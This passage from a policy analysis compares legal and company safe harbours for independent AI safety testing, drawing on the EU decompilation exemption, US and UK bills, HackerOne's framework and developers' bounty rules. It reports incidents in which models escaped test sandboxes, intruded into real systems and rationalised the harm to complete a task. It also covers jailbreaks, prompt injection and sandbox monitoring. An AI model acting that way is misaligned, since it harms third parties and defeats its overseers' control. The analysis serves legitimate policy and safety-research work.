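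The Commission reviewed the directive as a whole, as it had promised when ministers approved the text in December 1990. The review, the European Commission's *Relazione della Commissione al Consiglio, al Parlamento europeo e al Comitato economico* (2000), appeared in April 2000. The Commission based it largely on a study that outside consultants had completed in 1997. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Patent law*, the Commission concluded that the directive had achieved its objectives and did not seem to need amending, citing the industry's growth and a fall in piracy. In slides for a later meeting, the European Commission (2006) also credited the directive with more jobs, common rules on programs written by employees, and "the switch to open systems".

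The switch to open systems is the only one of these benefits obviously connected to interoperability, and it had other causes, including the spread of the internet. None of these findings shows how often companies decompiled programs or whether they kept to the limits.

The small number of EU cases is hard to interpret. Companies may be obeying the rule. They may seldom need it, because they can watch a program run, as WPL did, or get the information from the owner. Or they may be breaking it unnoticed, since an owner who sees that a rival's product can open its files cannot easily tell how the rival learned to do so. Weston's few interviews suggested that some engineers break the ban on sharing without knowing it, which gives this last explanation a little support. All three could be partly true.

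Nearly all this experience also dates from a time when decompilation was slow and expensive. The expense gave a program's owner a head start over imitators and gave rivals a reason to buy the information if the price was reasonable. AI has now removed much of that expense, as Mandel and colleagues' tests showed. If high costs were the main reason for the lack of disputes, breaches could become much more common but no easier to detect. The exemption's history is therefore weak evidence that a purpose limit can prevent misuse by itself.

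### Proposals to change the directive

Most proposals to revise the directive have been about the needs of software developers. Weston and Shemtov, for example, proposed amendments on the sharing of interface information and the price an owner may charge for it. In a May 2025 discussion paper, Schmitz, who works on legal support for the Commission's Interoperable Europe Portal, proposed leaving Article 6 as it is and adding three rules about open source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse under a licence. The Commission has not endorsed the paper.

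The first new rule would let developers link their program to open source code where interoperability requires it and keep their own licence for the program. Schmitz reasons that if the law lets people decompile secret code for interoperability, it should not be stricter about code that is already public. He describes Article 6 as a right to retrieve source code and reuse the parts that are needed. But the article lets people use the information they find and gives them no general right to reuse the code, which weakens the comparison.

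The second rule would clarify which licence applies to software that developers build with open source tools and libraries. The third would cover programs that AI generates from existing open source code. Developers could distribute such a program if the original licences were permissive. If an original licence required new versions to stay open on similar terms, the new program would need a compatible licence. None of the three rules would protect research or testing, and the paper discusses using AI to write programs but not to reverse engineer them.

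The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, agreed that the changes would bring more certainty but was very cautious about them. It thought the organisations behind open source licences should clarify them. It also warned that the Commission is usually hesitant to update existing directives and would want "factual and substantial evidence" that the law was leading to differences between member states. Schmitz replied that the EU does update directives when circumstances change, as with toy safety, and that questions from the portal's users showed the changes were needed.

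Anyone proposing an EU exemption for AI safety testing would probably face a similar demand for evidence. At present, they could offer a few known account suspensions and researchers' own reports of work they have avoided.

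## The case for a statutory right to test AI systems for safety

Any developer could protect outside testers by changing its terms, but people who want a law argue that most have not done so despite having had years to do it. In July 2023 the leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo asking the US Congress to act, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complain that few of the companies had kept the promise almost a year later. All three also worked on the 2024 comparison of company policies.

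By their account, several companies have indicated that they will not change their policies until the government makes them. They do not name the companies, so nobody can check this, but it is plausible. A company lawyer who approves a safe harbour accepts a risk that the law does not require and that competitors can avoid. A law would apply the same rule to every developer.

A statutory right would also let people test without asking first, which matters most to those companies are least likely to invite. According to the memo, research labs with direct connections to the companies do much of the existing work. Thousands of less well connected researchers may be unwilling to risk breaking the companies' terms.

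A company can also withdraw its permission. In summer 2026 Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to a September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. Anthropic had a good reason, because earlier models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. But the outside testers had no right to continue, and a right to test deployed models would not have given them one, because these models were unreleased.

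Finally, a statute can void contract terms that contradict it, as Article 8 of the Software Directive does for decompilation. Otherwise, developers could remove the right through their terms of service, and it would protect almost nobody.

Klyman and colleagues want Congress to add the safe harbour to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researchers' access to social media data. Section 9 of that bill would protect research on social media platforms but probably not on AI services. They also want the Defense Department to expand a bounty programme that pays people for finding security holes in AI models so that it covers unsafe behaviour too. The memo contains draft text for the bounties but none for the safe harbour, so it doesn't specify exactly which testing the law would protect.

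The memo also dismisses the danger too quickly when it claims that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. A capable state might find them, but a less skilled criminal could still benefit from someone else's jailbreak. The memo's better answer is that a safe harbour would protect only research that follows strict rules.

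### The Hacking Policy Council's draft

Some of the same researchers had already argued for rules with a narrower purpose in 2024, when they and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for security research, asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on circumvention. The council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) sets out the proposed wording.

The exemption would cover "good-faith AI trustworthiness research", which means testing a program solely to investigate "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". Testers would have to work in an environment designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. They would have to use what they learned primarily to make the AI system more trustworthy, and they could not use or keep that information in a way that helped anyone infringe copyright. The Council took these safeguards from existing exemptions,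 including the one for security research.

Like Article 6, the draft limits both the purpose of the act and the use of the results, but its limits on the results are looser. The word "primarily" allows other uses, such as a conference talk that wins clients for the tester, and the draft does not forbid testers to share what they find.

The draft is surprisingly narrow in another respect. The tester must have lawfully acquired the device the AI system runs on or have authorisation from the computer's owner or operator. This suits someone who has downloaded a model or bought a robot. But if a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is the operator, and on a natural reading the tester would still need its permission. The draft also expressly provides no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Klyman and colleagues accept in their memo that, for this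 reason, a copyright exemption would not be enough by itself.

The proposal had influential supporters. In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office, urging it to consider extending the existing exemption for security research to safety flaws, "where safety includes bias and other harmful outputs". He also wanted any exemption to include clear signs of good faith. In *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, Cohen welcomed the letter on behalf of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes and would benefit from more testing. The Justice Department's computer crime section also backed an exemption for good-faith research into harmful outputs. Its endorsement is perhaps the most telling, because its prosecutors would have to deal with criminals who falsely claimed the exemption.

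The Copyright Office refused the request. Its head thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

### Bills in the United States

American legislators have since written many AI bills, but few seem to have taken up the idea. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), disclose.io reviewed ten measures in seven states, four of which had become law by August. They require large developers to do things like publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. Several mention "good faith", but only when covering developers' statements or employees who report wrongdoing, not independent testing. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, had no provision for security research either. It would also have stopped states from imposing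 new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covered, which might have prevented a state from creating a right to test.

The review is mainly about people who use an AI model to look for flaws in other systems, but one of its concerns also applies to people who test the model itself. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that resembles an attack, including one from a tester who asks for malicious code to see whether the model will write it. The review describes this effect as an inference, since no state orders developers to filter prompts.

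It proposes that each bill should say that nothing in it requires developers to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. A developer's lawyers could cite this provision in support of allowing such research, but the developer could still block it. The proposal also depends on authorisation, as does Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which the review recommends to other states. Authorisation is a sensible way to distinguish a hired security tester from an intruder, but it does not help someone who wants to test a model without the developer's agreement.

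Other proposals offer legal protection to developers. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described plans to revive California's SB 813 and introduce similar bills elsewhere. Under these bills, an AI company could volunteer for certification by an independent body and receive protection from some legal risks in return, but people who test its models uninvited would get no protection.

### Laws for security researchers

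People who look for flaws in ordinary software have campaigned for protection for much longer. In the United States, Justice Department policy since 2022 has been that prosecutors enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "should decline prosecution" for good-faith security research. McLaughlin (2024), in *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms*, reported that cybersecurity experts wanted the department to extend the same protection to people who test AI. But the policy says that nobody can rely on it to claim a legal right. It also binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

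**The United Kingdom** may soon have a defence in statute, but a very narrow one. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and researchers have no defence that they were looking for flaws in good faith. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one in December 2025, and the government announced a reform of the act in May 2026. People briefed on the plans described them to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. The defence would:

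- apply only to scanning systems that face the internet;
- require researchers to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before they could confirm that it was real;
- require them to do the work personally; and
- cover only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council.

About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the workforce. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. A similar rule for AI would let an accredited tester notice that a jailbreak worked once, but not repeat it a few hundred times to measure how often it works.

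The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. The security industry replies that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This supports the case for an AI exemption, but the claim comes from an industry that wants the law changed, and a lack of reported problems is fairly weak evidence.

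Some British campaigners go further. According to a May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), researchers at a 2026 conference called Britain the only major western economy with no statutory defence for cybersecurity professionals. But American researchers are protected from prosecution by a policy, not a statute, and a later administration could withdraw it.

Parliament has mostly discussed whether to hold a review. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* reports that MPs proposed two reviews in February 2026, one of them on the need for a statutory defence, but withdrew the proposals after ministers gave assurances. A group of peers then proposed a review that would also consider other countries' laws. The Lords committee had not reached their amendment by early September.

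A draft from **Latvia** is much closer to Article 6. In July 2026 its Ministry of Defence proposed letting security researchers probe the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure without permission. An August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) analyses the text. Researchers could access data only as far as necessary to discover a vulnerability. Their actions would have to be necessary to identify, verify or report it, and could not place a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its security, data or operation. An organisation that received a report would have to fix the problem and tell the national authority. According to the ministry's explanatory note, organisations cannot use the terms of their own reporting programmes to narrow these rights.

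*Policy Pulse* objects that the draft never mentions the researcher's intentions. Protection depends partly on what happens to the system, so a careful researcher could lose it because a fragile server crashed. The ministry's approach has an advantage, since courts can establish a crash more easily than a state of mind, but it would work badly for AI models. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent puts no strain on its servers and endangers no data. A rule based only on effects on the system would protect that person whatever they meant to do with the answer.

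The draft also does not change Latvia's criminal law. According to the explanatory note, access within the rules would not be a crime, but the note does not bind prosecutors or courts. A month before the consultation opened, police started criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a data breach.

### An illustrative clause based on Article 6

The structure of Article 6 can be adapted to AI testing, though neither the memo to Congress nor the Hacking Policy Council's draft mentions the article. The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

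> **Testing AI models for safety**
>
> 1. Anyone with lawful access to a deployed model may test it without the developer's permission, and may bypass its safeguards, where this is necessary to find, measure or verify a safety flaw. Another person may do so on their behalf. A safety flaw is a tendency to produce harmful output or a weakness in the safeguards against it.
> 2. The tester must record the purpose and method beforehand, send no more queries than the purpose requires, and take reasonable care not to harm other people, their data or the service.
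> 3. The tester may use the results only to assess or improve the safety of AI systems and may share them only as far as that purpose requires. The tester may not use them to train a competing model or to commit an unlawful act.
> 4. This clause does not protect testing that unreasonably prejudices the developer's legitimate interests. Damage to its reputation from an accurate finding is not such prejudice.
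> 5. Contract terms contrary to this clause are void. Protected testing does not infringe copyright, violate trade secrets, breach rules against circumvention or count as unauthorised access to a computer.
> 6. A developer may not suspend an account because of protected testing. If it does so by mistake, it must restore the account when the tester produces the record required by paragraph 2.

| Element | Article 6 and related rules | Illustrative clause | Change |
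|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Making an independently created program interoperable | Finding, measuring or verifying a safety flaw | Rewritten |
| Necessity | Decompilation is indispensable and the information is not readily available | Testing is necessary | Loosened |
| Extent | Only the necessary parts of the program | Only the necessary queries, with reasonable care | Rewritten |
| Who may act | Someone with a right to use a copy, or a person acting for them | Someone with lawful access, or a person acting for them | "Copy" replaced |
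| Use of results | Only for interoperability | Only for safety | Same structure |
| Sharing | Only if the new program's interoperability requires it | As far as safety requires | Rewritten |
| Rival products | No program substantially similar in its expression | No training of a competing model | Adapted |
| Owner's interests | No unreasonable prejudice | The same, except for damage from accurate findings | Narrowed |
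| Contrary terms | Void | Void | Unchanged |
| Other laws and account suspensions | Not covered | Covered | New |

Purpose is the hardest element to transfer to safety testing. A firm that decompiles a program for interoperability normally ends up with a product, such as the accounting firm's converter, which a court can examine. A safety test may produce only a list of answers, and it may find no flaw. Under the clause, testers therefore write down beforehand what they are trying to learn and how. This takes an honest tester little effort, but a dishonest one could also write a convincing record.

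A legislator would also have to decide how broadly to define "safety". The Hacking Policy Council's draft includes copyright infringement, so it would cover the purpose of Reid Southen's research on Midjourney. The illustrative clause would cover it only if a court counted infringing images as harmful output. A broad definition protects more useful research but makes it easier to describe almost any use of a model as a test.

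Article 6 lets people decompile only when the information they need is not already available. This condition would defeat the purpose of a right to test AI systems, which is to check developers' safety results independently. A developer could publish its own results and then argue that nobody needed to repeat the tests. The word "indispensable" would also cause problems, because a developer could nearly always argue that a tester measuring a failure rate could have used fewer queries. "Necessary", the word in Latvia's draft, still limits testers but gives a court more room for judgment.

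Article 6 gives rights to people who may use a copy of a program, but most people who use AI models have only an account. The term "lawful access" covers both. Article 6 also lets someone else act on the user's behalf. That rule carries over easily and avoids the British plan's requirement to do everything personally, so a professor could supervise students, for example. Testers also increasingly use AI agents. According to *Policy Pulse*, a US appeals court in August 2026 treated an AI agent as a tool and held that the user who directs it is the one accessing a website. By the same reasoning, a tester could use an agent and would be responsible for what it did.

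The ban on sharing has to change most. Under Article 6, the accounting firm that accidentally found a dangerous flaw had no clear right to warn anyone. A safety exemption with that restriction would be almost useless. The illustrative clause allows sharing that serves safety, but leaves open whether testers must notify the developer first and how much they may publish.

The ban on building a copycat program has a close equivalent in paragraph 3, which forbids testers from using the answers for model extraction. But paragraph 3 does not bind anyone else who trains a model on answers that a tester has published.

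Article 6(3), which protects the owner's legitimate interests, needs an exception for accurate findings if it is to apply to safety testing. Almost any serious finding could drive away a developer's customers, and Anthropic's consumer terms already forbid conduct that exposes the company to reputational harm. Without the exception, a developer could argue that the law did not protect the most important discoveries. The developer could still reasonably object if, for example, a tester slowed the service for everyone else or published other customers' data.

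The rule that contrary terms are void carries over unchanged, and it would override the bans on bypassing safeguards in the main developers' terms. But it would do little to prevent the most common sanction, losing access to the account. The accounting firm keeps its copy of the program on its own computer, whereas an AI developer can close a tester's account in seconds, and the tester may never learn why. Paragraph 6 therefore creates a technical safe harbour. But a developer could still suspend a tester it mistook for an attacker. The tester would then have to identify themselves and show the record to get the account back, which would be awkward for anyone who wanted to see how the model treats ordinary users.

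Paragraph 5 would be the hardest to enact because it affects several areas of law. Article 6 is an exception only to copyright. An AI clause with the same scope would leave testers exposed to claims over computer misuse and trade secrets, and the criminal case in Latvia is a reason to address those laws in the clause itself rather than in an explanatory note.

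## The case for permission granted by AI developers

A developer could give testers most of the protection in that clause by changing its terms. It can waive parts of its contract, promise not to sue and keep testers' accounts open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders should assess leading AI companies, points out that developers can approximate a safe harbour this way before any law passes. They would publish explicit permission to test, set up reporting channels for many kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws.

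Supporters mainly argue that this approach is fast. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's Ilona Cohen says that companies are deploying AI much faster than laws can keep up, and that everyone is at risk if people are reluctant to test it. None of the bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* contains a safe harbour, whereas OpenAI widened its own in 2024 after reading a draft of one paper. Companies can also use disclose.io's free standard clause, *Safe Harbor*, and only have to replace the words in brackets.

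Developers can also adapt their rules as their models change. When OpenAI moved its bounty programme for biological risks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, earlier applicants did not have to reapply.

### The proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues drafted two sets of promises for companies to adopt. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would protect anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would:

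- make no claim against them for circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act;
- treat their research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
- waive any of its terms that forbade the research, for that purpose only; and
- make it known that they had acted in good faith if someone else sued them.

Unlike the security promises of the time, these would cover every kind of flaw, including all the outputs that the company's usage policy prohibits.

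In return, testers would examine only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, and could not restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests. It would also hear appeals and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. The word "reasonable" allows for mistakes, which seems unavoidable.

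The group's most important condition for the legal safe harbour is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. If a dispute reached court, the tester would have to show they had followed the rules.

The paper offers two solutions to disputes over accounts. A company could let trusted bodies, such as universities and nonprofits, approve researchers in advance. Each body would have its own API keys, so the company could trace queries to it and hold it responsible for misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but explain its decisions and let researchers appeal, ideally to independent reviewers.

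Advance approval would spread the work among many organisations, but the paper warns that a company might choose very few partners or exclude its critics. Testers would also need permission again, though from a university rather than the developer. An appeals process lets them start testing without permission, but they could lose access while waiting for a decision.

Both safe harbours concern only the company's own actions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately generating some content, especially certain images, is a crime in some places even when done as a test. They think governments may have to pass laws to protect such research.

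### HackerOne's standard promise

The idea soon spread beyond the original group. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) announced a second paper, with 34 authors, that offered legal wording for developers to adopt. On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a framework that any of its customers can adopt. HackerOne says the framework aligns with the recommendations in that second paper and in Klyman and colleagues' memo to Congress.

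HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is less than a page long. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, including testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The words "unintended outcome" matter most for AI safety because they cover a harmful answer even if nobody has broken into a system.

The statement protects only research on systems that the company owns or controls, and only if the tester reports it to the company while the programme is active. Someone who published a study without reporting it would have no protection. A tester who found nothing wrong should apparently report that too. Article 6 of the EU directive, by contrast, never requires people who decompile a program to tell its owner.

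To act in good faith, testers must design their work to avoid harm and use what they learn "primarily" to make the system, or the people who use it, safer. The statement gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and reverse engineering or copying a system to create a competing product. The statement is stricter on competing products than Article 6, which does not rule them out.

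The company then promises to exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service that would interfere with it. It also promises not to sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

HackerOne's launch announcement describes the last promise as "supporting researchers if third parties pursue claims", but the company does not have to pay for a lawyer or cover any damages. The 2024 proposal had the same gap. Its abstract referred to "indemnifying" research, which normally means covering the researcher's losses, but the draft promises did not include this.

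The statement does not provide a technical safe harbour either. Waiving the terms of service removes the usual reason for suspending a tester, but the statement would not require a company to restore an account it had suspended by mistake.

The statement also leaves open who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne's guidance to customers says that a company should not decide this alone or remove protection retroactively. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practices and standards. This is good advice, but HackerOne names no arbitrator, and it is unclear whether this guidance, which is a help page, binds a company that has adopted only the statement.

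A company that adopts the framework gets a badge on its HackerOne page, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch the protection off. But adoption does not change which systems the company's programme covers, so the badge is of little use to AI testers if the programme excludes the company's models. HackerOne enables its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version.

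None of the leading AI developers appears to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. The entry for the safe harbour is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty programme from May 2026, and OpenAI's page on reporting security flaws does not mention the framework. CyberScoop noted at the launch that Anthropic and OpenAI generally keep tighter control of outside research. OpenAI, for instance, selects members of its red teaming network through applications and decides what they work on. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

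### What OpenAI and Anthropic cover

Both companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws. They differ more on harmful model behaviour, though neither gives outsiders general permission to test for it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional security flaws | Covered | Covered |
| Flaws in AI agents | Some, such as ways round Claude Code's permission prompts | Covered if the harm is serious enough |
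| Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Excluded, but reports welcome by email | Excluded, except in private campaigns |
| Promise not to sue | For security research | None in the bounty announcement or on the disclosure page |

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find technical flaws in its websites and apps. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

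Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, yet the company asks people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. Anyone who does so may be sending Anthropic proof that they broke the policy. Anthropic is unlikely to punish people for reports it asked for, and they could argue that the request amounted to permission. But the bounty policy addresses people who "encounter" such problems, which does not clearly include those who go looking for them. Anthropic also offers bounties for flaws in its classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, so it welcomes some testing of its safeguards under separate rules.

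In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened more of its models' behaviour to outside testers by announcing a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but are not security flaws. One of these is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in, say, a web page, and a user's AI agent follows them and leaks the user's data. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The programme also accepts reports of other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material.

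Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers. Applicants to its biology programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI may also reward other findings case by case if they show a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. That standard suits individual bugs better than patterns in a model's behaviour. A researcher who found that a model gave dangerous medical advice in 3% of conversations would have an important result, but perhaps no specific fix to offer.

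A bounty is also different from a promise not to sue. OpenAI's announcement contains no such promise, and neither does its disclosure page, which refers readers to the bounty programme's rules for details. But the bounty helps explain the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI has solicited tests for prompt injection but has not solicited tests of general jailbreaks from the public.

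### How much a promise is worth

A company that can grant permission quickly can also withdraw it quickly. Anthropic reserves the right to change its bounty policy at any time by publishing a new one. The old policy still covers flaws people have already disclosed, but a tester halfway through a study may not have disclosed any yet.

In May 2026, Anthropic closed its older reporting programme and sent everyone to its bounty programme. HackerOne's record shows that the older programme had the safe harbour for conventional security research, but the entry for the bounty programme is blank. This may make little practical difference, because Anthropic kept its own promise not to sue. Even in the older programme, Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, contrary to HackerOne's guidance. A researcher who relied on the safe harbour badge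 would have had to work out whether its text or Anthropic's took precedence.

The record since 2024 also weakens the argument from speed. More than two and a half years after Longpre and colleagues published their draft, neither company's public policies clearly protect uninvited research on jailbreaks. Developers could adopt the promises quickly, so the delay probably reflects reluctance. Some of that reluctance is reasonable, because a developer that invited everyone to attack its safeguards would find it harder to identify real attackers.

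Another weakness is that a promise binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne's statement says this explicitly and adds that an adopting company cannot authorise research on anyone else's systems. Many AI products combine the work of several companies. Suppose a bank offers a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank can permit people to test its chatbot, but a jailbreak might also breach the model developer's terms, which the bank cannot waive. OpenAI likewise requires testers to respect third parties' terms when testing connections between its agents and outside services.

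Relying on separate promises from developers also makes it hard to test whether a flaw in one model affects others. Longpre and Appel complain that researchers often report a flaw to one developer when it affects several. To check whether a jailbreak works on five companies' models, a tester would need five promises, each with its own scope and conditions. A standard text would help, but only if all five companies adopted it.

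A company cannot bind prosecutors, but supporters of developer promises have a good answer to part of this objection. A case under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually depends on a lack of authorisation. If the owner has permitted the test, that element is missing, whether a prosecutor or the company brings the case. This is why the standard texts call the research "authorized" as well as promising not to sue. GitHub, which hosts software projects, does both in its bounty programme. It also says that it will not notify law enforcement of good-faith violations or give a researcher's name to a third party without written permission.

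A developer's permission protects only the tests it covers. A tester who goes outside the listed systems loses that protection, and a developer cannot legalise content that the law forbids anyone to create. If HackerOne's reporting condition makes authorisation depend on a later report, the tester's legal position is also uncertain during the test. In its own guidance, HackerOne warns companies against creating this kind of uncertainty.

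Finally, supporters argue that voluntary standards can prepare the way for law. CyberScoop attributes the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research to years of advocacy by the cybersecurity community. Cohen wants the industry to do the same groundwork for AI, because the policy's wording does not necessarily cover all AI research. This history comes from advocates, and it does not show how much company promises contributed compared with lobbying or court cases.

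The department's policy has also influenced companies. IBM (2025), which opposed a right to decompile before 1991, now waives conflicting terms for people who look for security flaws, and its definition of good faith is almost the same as the department's. HackerOne's AI statement also adapts that definition. Companies and officials now share a standard for security research. HackerOne can name General Motors, the US Postal Service and Britain's Ministry of Defence as organisations that offer a safe harbour, but it has no comparable list of AI developers to show legislators.

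## The case for limiting protection to approved evaluators

A statutory right or a company's public promise would protect anyone who followed the rules. Some argue that deep testing is too risky to open that widely and should be left to vetted organisations. These approved evaluators would see far more than the public does, and some schemes would also protect them from retaliation. Everyone else's legal position would not change.

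Deep testing is risky partly because it often requires a model without its safeguards. A developer may give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, to measure the worst the model could do. A criminal who obtained that version could use it for harmful tasks without needing a jailbreak.

Some evaluators also want to examine the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for some time, and a model that works against its developer could already have done damage. Many risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model, and evaluators can't discover those by prompting the model. Apollo has an interest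 in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, working inside a developer with access like an employee's.

Companies are reluctant to show everybody information about their safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

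An evaluator with that much access becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both cases as near misses. A researcher working alone would probably be easier to steal from, which is a good reason to check an evaluator's security before handing over an unreleased model.

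### Tests that reached real systems

Incidents reported in the summer of 2026 made the danger of testing models without safeguards much less hypothetical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which the company's models entered real computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

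Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic counted four incidents of its own, excluding the British case.

Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admits that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence and had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in its security work earlier in the year. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully explained which models and period its review of 141,006 test runs covered.

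Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the model should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no outside connection except to the model's own API. Before every evaluation, evaluators should verify this isolation and have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to stray outside it.

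Each prompt should state the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear order even if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false. In the July incidents, a false statement like this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. A monitor that has the permitted scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside that scope.

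These incidents are strong evidence for such practices but weaker evidence for vetting, since the organisations involved already had approval and one was part of a government. Still, if specialists can make these mistakes, less experienced testers with the same access would probably make more of them.

People who test only public versions do not have the same access. Anthropic's released models have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, and the new practices do not apply to customers using safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. Someone who sends the public version of Claude a thousand medical questions to see how often it gives dangerous advice does not need a sandbox, so the incidents are a poor reason to make that person seek approval.

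The distinction is less clear for jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak removes some of the safeguards. If the tester has also given the model software tools and an internet connection, the test could begin to resemble the tests that went wrong. A law could require isolation for tests of a model's hacking ability without requiring approval for every kind of test. The illustrative clause's duty to take reasonable care would arguably already require such isolation.

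### The EU Code of Practice

The EU already has a written promise not to retaliate against approved evaluators. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as its drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and developers who sign it can use it to show the Commission's AI Office that they comply.

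Developers who sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. If a developer cannot find anyone suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, it may go ahead but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The European policy group interface had asked for a similar four-week search in its comments on a draft. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, but the final code leaves developers to select them.

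After release, developers must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

- the most capable version on the market, as regards the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, if available; and
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought if available.

Developers also promise that they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators because of their testing or publications. This amounts to a legal and a technical safe harbour in one sentence. It applies as long as the evaluators:

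- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission;
- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as legally feasible;
- do not deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public;
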